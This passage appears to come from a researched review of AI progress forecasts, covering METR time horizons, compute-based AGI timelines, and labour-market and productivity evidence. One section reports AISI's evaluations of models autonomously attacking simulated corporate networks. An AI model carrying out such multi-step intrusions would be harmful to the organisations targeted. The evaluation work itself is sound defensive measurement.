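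These figures are also averages over more than a year. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so each of the latest index points may be worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Noahpinion summarises two economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who are more doubtful because each unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before.

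Any acceleration could also reach a limit. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computation went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, so if a model produced ideas faster, there might not be enough chips to test them. AI might also improve only some parts of training. If two steps each use half the computation and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Some past improvements helped mainly in very large models, so better algorithms may bring little without more computation.

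The feedback needs only skill at improving algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad abilities that matter for most work. Progress in this narrow skill could accelerate while the broad abilities kept improving at their old pace, for instance because they depend on data that better algorithms don't supply. A laboratory could then see rapid progress in software and mathematics alongside slow progress in nursing or law. How far the rapid progress would transfer to the slower fields is an input to the model.

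### Measured progress in cyber attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government organisation, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI measures a model's skill at cyber attack by its time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. A task's length is an estimate of how long a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

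AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

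These tests cannot measure how much better Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are than earlier models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare old and new models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. It is therefore unclear whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump.

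AISI also uses two simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. That later version was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

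In both ranges the network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it. The results are good evidence that models can sustain a long attack, but they don't show how likely one is to succeed against an organisation with working defences. However, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and thinks a larger budget would have raised the scores further.

### General skill or targeted training?

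AISI compared its trend for cyber attack with METR's for software engineering, a related but broader skill. By AISI's calculation, the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, close to the 4.7 months for cyber attack. One would expect similar rates if models became better at attacking systems because they became better at programming, but the rates may instead be similar because developers trained for both skills at once.

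The later version of Mythos Preview did better at the cyber ranges than the earlier one, although both were the same model, so the improvement probably came from further training and not from a larger network. Anthropic hasn't published what that training contained. It could have been practice at security problems, or at long programming tasks of any kind.

Controlled experiments give only indirect evidence that skill at programming transfers to AI research and cyber attack. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised a small model's programming score by 11 points, so skill can transfer between related technical subjects. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues tested cyber attack.

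For AI research, the case for targeted training is stronger, because laboratories say they are aiming at it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the industry has given up seeking general intelligence in favour of coding and AI research in particular. Contrary to the usual expectation, Reed thinks superhuman ability in every field need not follow soon after AI research is automated, because a system can become very good at what its developers measure and remain poor at other things. The developers' test results that Cunningham and colleagues cite fit this account fairly well, since models did best at optimisation, where a program can score every attempt, and much worse at complex debugging. But Reed's account also requires skill at coding to transfer only weakly to other work. The laboratories' data on their own research can't show that, because nearly all of that research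 involves code.

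## How are dates for human-level AI forecast from language-model trends?

To put a date on human-level AI, a forecaster has to decide what would count as human-level, estimate how far today's models are from it, and assume how fast they will close the gap. Since 2020, forecasters have measured the gap in computation, test scores, loss and the length of tasks that models can complete.

### Counting the brain's computation

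Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. She meant one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and estimated that amount in six ways. Epoch AI summarises them, with the weight she gave to each:

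| Starting point | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
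| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. Some of the inputs are bold assumptions. For the evolutionary estimate, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

Cotra gave the most weight to the estimates based on brain-sized networks. She estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, converted this into a number of parameters using the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks, and used scaling laws to find how many training examples such a network needs. She also had to decide how much experience makes up one example. She called this the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It may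 range from a fraction of a second of reading for predicting the next token to months for judging a business strategy.

To convert the computation required into dates, Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. While these trends last, the computation a developer can afford grows tenfold about every 2.6 years. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians for required computation differ by a factor of 100,000, so choosing one over the other moves the date by about 13 years. Cotra considered horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. Her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

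Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* called this the best method available at the time. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing how much scaling would achieve, but finds that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Her estimate of how fast algorithms improve probably accounts for part of the error. She relied on a study of image recognition, whereas Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled every year, or doubled about every 8 months. At that rate, affordable computation grows tenfold every 1.3 years and the wait is about half as long. Better data can correct an input like this one. The method's weakest assumption is that the computation done by a brain over its lifetime, or by evolution, indicates how much is needed to train a network, which nobody has shown.

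### Extending GPT-3's test scores

Lukas Finnveden started from language models instead of the brain in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). He grouped the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions into 11 categories of test. He then rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the highest possible score. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 0.5.

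He then plotted the rescaled scores against each model's loss rather than its size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so a plot against size would have made the small ones look too good. Finally, he extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves and used a scaling law to work out how much computation each further drop in loss would take.

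Finnveden concluded that nearly perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times the computation, at a cost of about $1 billion. He thought 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He expected better algorithms and 5 to 10 years of falling hardware prices to reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion. He thought a model with such scores could automate customer service and routine assistant work, but probably not most of the economy.

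The trend itself has held up fairly well. When Finnveden added GPT-4 in 2023, its average on the four benchmarks with published scores matched the curves' prediction, although two scores were below their predicted values and one was above. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* also found that averages are easier to predict than single tasks.

The method is weakest in the step from test scores to human-level ability. Researchers had picked tests of suitable difficulty for the models of the time, and none of the tests required long-term planning or new scientific ideas. Finnveden had to use Cotra's framework to connect scores to human-level ability. He noticed that the number of parameters needed for nearly perfect scores was close to her median for a transformative model. This mildly supports her estimate of size but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about horizon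 length.

### How long until a reader can tell?

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to infer from a model's loss whether it can do human-level work, without using test scores, an approach they call direct. They assume that if an expert can't distinguish a model's work from a human professional's, the model must be at least as competent as the professional.

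The gap between a model's loss, L, and the lowest achievable loss, E, also measures how easy the model is to detect. It is the average evidence, per token of human writing, that a perfect judge gains about whether a person or the model wrote the text. If the judge starts with even odds and stops at a level of confidence γ, their result simplifies to:

k ≈ s × (2γ − 1) × ln(γ / (1 − γ)) / (L − E)

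Here k is the number of tokens the judge must read, and a human expert needs s times as much text as a perfect judge. At 90% confidence, the terms containing γ come to 1.76. Chinchilla's loss is 0.246 above E, so a perfect judge would recognize its text as machine-written after about 7 tokens, and an expert with s = 50 would need about 360.

A transformative model would have to pass for human over much longer texts. Staff at Epoch AI guessed that k should be between about 3,000 and 140,000 tokens, and s between 10 and 290. If k is 20,000 and s is 50, both middling values, L − E has to fall to 0.0044. According to the 2022 scaling law, that takes about 10³⁵ operations, over 100 billion times as many as training Chinchilla took.

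This result is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Loss falls so slowly with added computation that requiring a text ten times as long multiplies the computation needed by about 3 million. The target of 0.0044 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty about E. The 2024 re-estimate, which Besiroglu also worked on, raised E by 0.13, and with its constants the same target takes about 3 × 10³² operations, roughly 400 times fewer than in the original calculation.

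Barnett and Besiroglu regard their estimate of the computation required as a soft upper bound, because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. For example, a Go program can beat every human with moves that no human would make. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the computation requirement with projected trends in algorithms, investment and hardware to forecast a date. After adjusting for the upper bound, Barnett centred his estimate of the requirement on 10³² operations, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

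Experiments could narrow the range, which is an advantage over Cotra's method. To measure s, for example, volunteers could read a text one word at a time and press a key once they were 90% sure who wrote it. The weakest assumption is that a low average loss means competent work, since one false step ruins a 20,000-token proof but hardly affects the average loss.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress by how long tasks take people. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

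P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, α sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR plots the logarithm of h against models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

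Suppose h is 60 minutes and α is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The model then succeeds at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of 4-hour tasks. Its horizon is 12 minutes for 80% success and 18 seconds for 99% success.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days among models since 2024. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic have estimated a doubling time of about four months.

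Some forecasters treat a task of one working month, about 167 hours, as a milestone. Getting there from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings:

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | January 2028 |

These dates look more precise than they are. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows the true starting point. A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the invented example, reaching the same task length at 80% success takes another 2.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that extends the wait from 13.5 months to almost 23.

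The length of a task also depends on who does it. On maintenance tasks from METR's own software, its engineers were about 10 times as fast as the people it had hired to set the times. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, nearly the whole distance in the table. So a task that takes a newcomer a month may take someone who knows the code two days, and a forecast has to specify which of them the model would replace.

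The tasks have clear goals and results that a program can check, and Naam thinks benchmarks overstate AI's ability at real work for this reason. The trend may also depend on spending. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an informal analysis, finds that task length rises with training computation, though release date predicts it better. If developers increase training computation more slowly, the doubling time will probably lengthen.

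### Does capability have a unit?

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 it has grown by 14 or 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. At 15 points a year, the best score would be around 230 at the end of 2030. But nobody knows what score would correspond to human-level AI, so this projection doesn't give a date for it.

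In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Lewis argues that capability has no true unit, unlike temperature, where a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's index has equal steps only because Epoch AI assumes that scores follow a particular S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and from 27% to 88% as three. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores about as well but gives different steps.

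Lewis points out that minutes, though a real unit, are a strange measure of capability. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, after a correction, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that gain of 426 was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the horizon may be growing exponentially because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, not because AI is improving exponentially. In METR's data, the share of tasks solved rises steadily, by about 6 percentage points with each doubling of the horizon.

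This objection is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another. It matters less for forecasts of dates, which require only a threshold and a measure that has followed a regular trend. The logarithm of the horizon can be that measure whether or not it is the true scale of capability.

Lewis's explanation of the faster progress since 2024 matters more for dates. METR's task set combines very short tasks with longer ones that require many correct steps. On the longer tasks, a small gain in reliability on each step produces a large gain on the whole task, as with answers that count only if every token is right. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones.

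Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve gets steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes on average 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the models released since then.

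Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the new benchmarks may simply distinguish more sharply between models, and the index may correctly allow for that. But METR's trend and the index's trend support each other less than they seem to, because the same change in tests could have made both rise faster. If so, the 89-day rate describes progress on METR's current long tasks, and progress on month-long tasks could be faster or slower.

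### What the forecasts are about

Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they cover different milestones. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, focuses on when AI could do all of the coding in AI research. Its December update, *AI Futures Model* (2025), reports that improvements to the group's model had moved its median date for this roughly three to five years later, a larger shift than new evidence had caused. The scenario had full coding automation in 2027, so a delay of that size moves it to the early 2030s. In April 2026, the project's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, and faster doubling implies an earlier date.

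The project also has to decide what horizon would be long enough. According to Lewis, it has considered 80% horizons from about 3 to 125 years of human work. The ends of that range are 5.4 doublings apart, which would take 22 months at four months per doubling and almost three years at 196 days per doubling.

By July 2026, about 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had forecast when "weakly general AI" would arrive, and about 1,900 had forecast when the "first general AI system" would. The first has to pass a Turing test, do well on a college entrance exam in mathematics, and learn an old video game. The second has to pass a harder Turing test and also assemble a model car.

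In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and a panel of experts. The institute defined general AI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
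| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Roughly the early 2030s |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The institute's dates are conditional on general AI arriving this century, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Without this condition, the experts' median would be later than 2050, in the year when the conditional probability of arrival reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8).

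The two Metaculus forecasts come from largely the same people, so the gap of about four years between them is a reasonable estimate of how much a stricter definition delays the forecast date. The gap of more than 17 years between Metaculus's stronger version and the institute's experts is harder to explain, because different people answered different questions. The institute's definition is stricter about professional work, but only the Metaculus definition requires skill with physical objects. Separating the effect of the definition from that of the forecasters' beliefs would require asking the same people both questions.

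How much the definition matters also depends on how well skills transfer. The institute's definition requires AI to master every occupation. Forecasters who believe in Epoch AI's "deep" world, where transfer is strong, will expect AI to do this soon after it masters coding, so they should give similar dates for every row of the table. If they instead believe in the "contingent" world, where skills are separate, they will expect some professions to lag by decades.

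In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) gives weight to both sides of this disagreement. He assigns a 70% probability to general AI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware, and 30% to the view that language models and anything like them will fail. He therefore expects either success within a couple of decades or a much longer wait, which a single median date would not show. He presents the arguments as a debate between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic cites the figure of 10³⁵ operations for a model that could write a scientific paper, and calculates that such a model would need 100,000 times as much text as seems to exist. The believer replies that models trained on code reason better in ordinary language, so they must be learning something general. Controlled experiments have since given mixed results on that claim.

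### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores as of June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, which combined extra training on scientific text with step-by-step reasoning and majority voting. Forecasters who extended the earlier trend could not have accounted for that combination.

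Experts seem to have made the same mistake more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, but it doesn't show how much earlier, since a model can beat expectations on benchmarks and still be far from outperforming professionals in every occupation.

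Patel's sceptic was also wrong to think that software-repair tasks were out of reach. In December 2023 he said that nobody had shown how reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities, and he cited GPT-4's score of 1.7% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. By February 2026, leading models could usually solve most of the problems in the test's verified version. Reinforcement learning raised performance on this kind of task, whether or not it adds new abilities.

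*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The project was grading its own predictions, although it had little to gain from finding them too fast. At that pace, a development that the scenario places two years after its publication would take about three years.

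## What effects on work and the economy are forecast, and what has been observed?

To forecast how much more the economy will produce and how many people will lose their jobs because of AI, economists usually estimate which tasks a language model can speed up, how much money this saves, and how many employers will start using one. Knowing when AI will match human ability wouldn't be enough to predict these effects.

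### Which tasks can a language model speed up?

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used O*NET, an American government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Raters labelled a task E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if it would need further software built around the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. The researchers then calculated three measures for each occupation, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels:

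α = E1
β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
ζ = E1 + E2

If a job has ten equally important tasks, with two labelled E1 and four labelled E2, its exposure is 20% under α, 40% under β and 60% under ζ.

Eloundou and colleagues' best-known result is that about 80% of American workers have jobs in which at least 10% of tasks are exposed to language models, and 19% have jobs in which at least half are. Both figures use a measure called β, which gives half weight to tasks that need extra software. According to the human raters, 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed if tasks that need extra software are excluded (α), and 49% do if those tasks count fully (ζ). The estimate therefore depends heavily on software that nobody had built when the raters did their work.

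The human raters were the researchers and contractors who reviewed OpenAI's models, so they knew language models better than most of the jobs. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and agreed with the humans 81% of the time about which ones a chatbot alone could speed up. But the humans and GPT-4 each put only about 15% of tasks in that group, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The method also gives little weight to how much each task matters to a job, and barbers were rated as fairly exposed.

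Exposure is not a forecast of job losses. Suppose a firm's accountants spend 40% of their time on exposed tasks and a model halves that time. They can then do the same work in 80% of the time, so the firm could employ 20% fewer accountants, or the same number could do 25% more work. The outcome depends largely on how much demand for accounting grows if its price falls. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these outcomes or predict when employers would adopt the technology.

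### From tasks to productivity

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used exposure estimates to forecast total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. His formula is a version of a standard result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu started from an estimate that about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, are exposed to AI. He assumed that employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested a saving of about 27% in labour costs, and labour makes up just over half of total costs, so the overall saving on an affected task is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

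The formula is a reasonable approximation for small changes, but its inputs came from early language models. Other inputs give very different gains over ten years:

| Share of tasks affected | Cost saving of 14.4% | Cost saving of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 20% (all the tasks he counted as exposed) | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| 50% (close to Eloundou and colleagues' ζ) | 7.2% | 15.0% |

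Transfer between skills matters to the forecast because it influences the share of tasks affected. The lower rows are more plausible if transfer is strong. If it is weak, developers will work through the profitable tasks one by one, and the share will grow slowly. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but assumes that AI affects more occupations, and more strongly.

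### The case for much faster growth

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on research. Making existing tasks cheaper raises output once, but making research more productive can raise growth every year. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields made advances with computation-heavy methods, even without more radical changes. Doubling productivity growth from 1% to 2% a year for a decade would leave productivity about 10% higher than it would otherwise be, roughly 16 times the gain Acemoglu forecasts.

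Some people expect much more. In July 2026, economists, technology executives and researchers signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The usual argument for very rapid growth assumes that machines can do nearly all work, including making more machines. At present, an economy that produces more does not automatically get more workers. If machines could replace workers, it could invest part of its output in more of them. In the simplest model of such an economy:

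growth rate = s × y − d

Here s is the share of output invested, y is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose the economy invests 25% of its output and 10% of the machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year, the economy grows by 15% a year and doubles in five years. If it produces 50 cents, growth is only 2.5%, which is not unusual today. Very rapid growth therefore requires machines that are cheap as well as capable.

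The weakest premise behind forecasts of rapid growth is that machines can do nearly all work. If people still have to do some necessary tasks, those tasks will increasingly hold back the rest, as happens in AI research when only the coding gets faster. Acemoglu's low estimate and the forecasts of rapid growth therefore differ mainly on how much of the economy AI can take over.

### Tests on paid work

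Researchers have tested models directly on work that people had done for pay. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had professionals averaging 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations and call for products such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a professional. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons.

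GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but someone has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews its work, and does the whole task herself if the work isn't good enough. Her expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, while a professional needed about 109 minutes to review its work and 404 minutes to do the task herself. GPT-5's work was better than a professional's on about 39% of tasks. If she reviews every result and redoes the other 61% of tasks herself, she spends an average of 360 minutes per task, which makes her only 1.12 times as fast as she would be alone. With GPT-4o, whose work was better on 12.5% of tasks, she would be slower than without AI. Even a model whose work was always better would make her only about 3.6 times as fast, unless she could review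 its work more quickly.

This calculation ignores the review that people's work also needs, which makes the savings from using models look smaller. But it also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which makes them look larger. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. The expected saving with GPT-5 was about $54 per task. If 60% of its entries lose and reviewers miss every catastrophic one, an average loss of $3,000 per catastrophic entry would cancel the saving.

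*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describes a harder test. The researchers collected 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers, in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the client's brief and files, and three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's work.

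The best agent, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. These were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so on average they were cheaper than the rest. Many failures were basic: some files were corrupt, and one agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The newer models also had better harnesses, which probably account for part of the improvement.

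GPT-5 beat professionals on 39% of GDPval tasks but passed on only 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects, probably mainly because the two tests cover different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index more often require an agent to check how a building looks from several angles or whether a game plays properly, and the agents were bad at finding and fixing their own mistakes in such work. Errors also have more chances to add up in large projects, as they do in long answers.

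It is harder to tell how far GDPval scores have risen. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter article, reports that Opus 5 scored 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, a variant that uses the Elo rating system from chess. An Elo rating shows how a model compares with others, but converting it into a share of wins over professionals would require a rating for the professionals. In Zhu's data, GDPval scores largely follow the general factor, so they may add little to what a broad capability index already shows.

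Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened its instructions so that it had to find out what was wanted. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams. Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI expect higher scores on such tests to go with greater usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a profession (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026).

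### More code, fewer extra products

Software is the best place to look for economic effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

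Much less of this work reached users. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage.

They explain the difference by weak links: people still have to do other parts of the work, such as deciding what to build. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists' standard formula shows how much this matters. If coding, C, and other human work, H, have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

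output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding (C) rises by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, not far from the observed 30%. Unlimited coding would raise output by 26%. These figures assume that C and H have equal weights. The limit on output resembles the one that Amdahl's law sets on AI research.

Review is one of the steps that limit how much AI can speed up work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company under a "2x mandate" as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before adding them to a program). The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

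The company's AI-written changes were as likely to be accepted as other changes of similar size, but took about 22% longer to get through the process. The equal acceptance rate may mean that the code was good enough, or that busy reviewers had become less strict. Counting later faults in code that no person had checked would help to show which explanation is right.

### Young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

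The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment starts at 100 in both groups of occupations and grows to 110 in the less exposed group, a 19% gap puts the exposed group at about 89. If the less exposed group grows to 130 instead, the same gap puts the exposed group at about 105, which is a rise in employment.

AI is a plausible cause of the gap, because junior staff often do the well-defined tasks that models do best. But Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that recent graduates were losing ground to other workers years before ChatGPT, and that only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI in September 2023. This timing makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to AI. A policy brief from SIEPR,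 an economic policy institute at Stanford, also cites studies in which hiring of exposed young workers began to weaken in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This is good evidence that something besides AI has hurt young workers. It is weaker evidence against the findings of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because they compare exposed and less exposed occupations within the same age group. They also found that the gap between these occupations kept widening after August 2025, as AI use spread, which is easier to explain if AI is at least part of the cause.

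Data on individual companies suggest the opposite. The economist Anders Humlum told NPR about a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. However, AI may not have caused that growth, because firms already growing can afford more AI and also hire more people. Researchers could test for this by comparing firms that had been growing equally fast before they adopted AI. Growing firms may also take business from competitors, which then hire fewer people.

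### From a test score to the economy

Adoption limits the economic effect of even a very good model. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, recent Census figures, all from the same survey question, show the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. A firm counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do.

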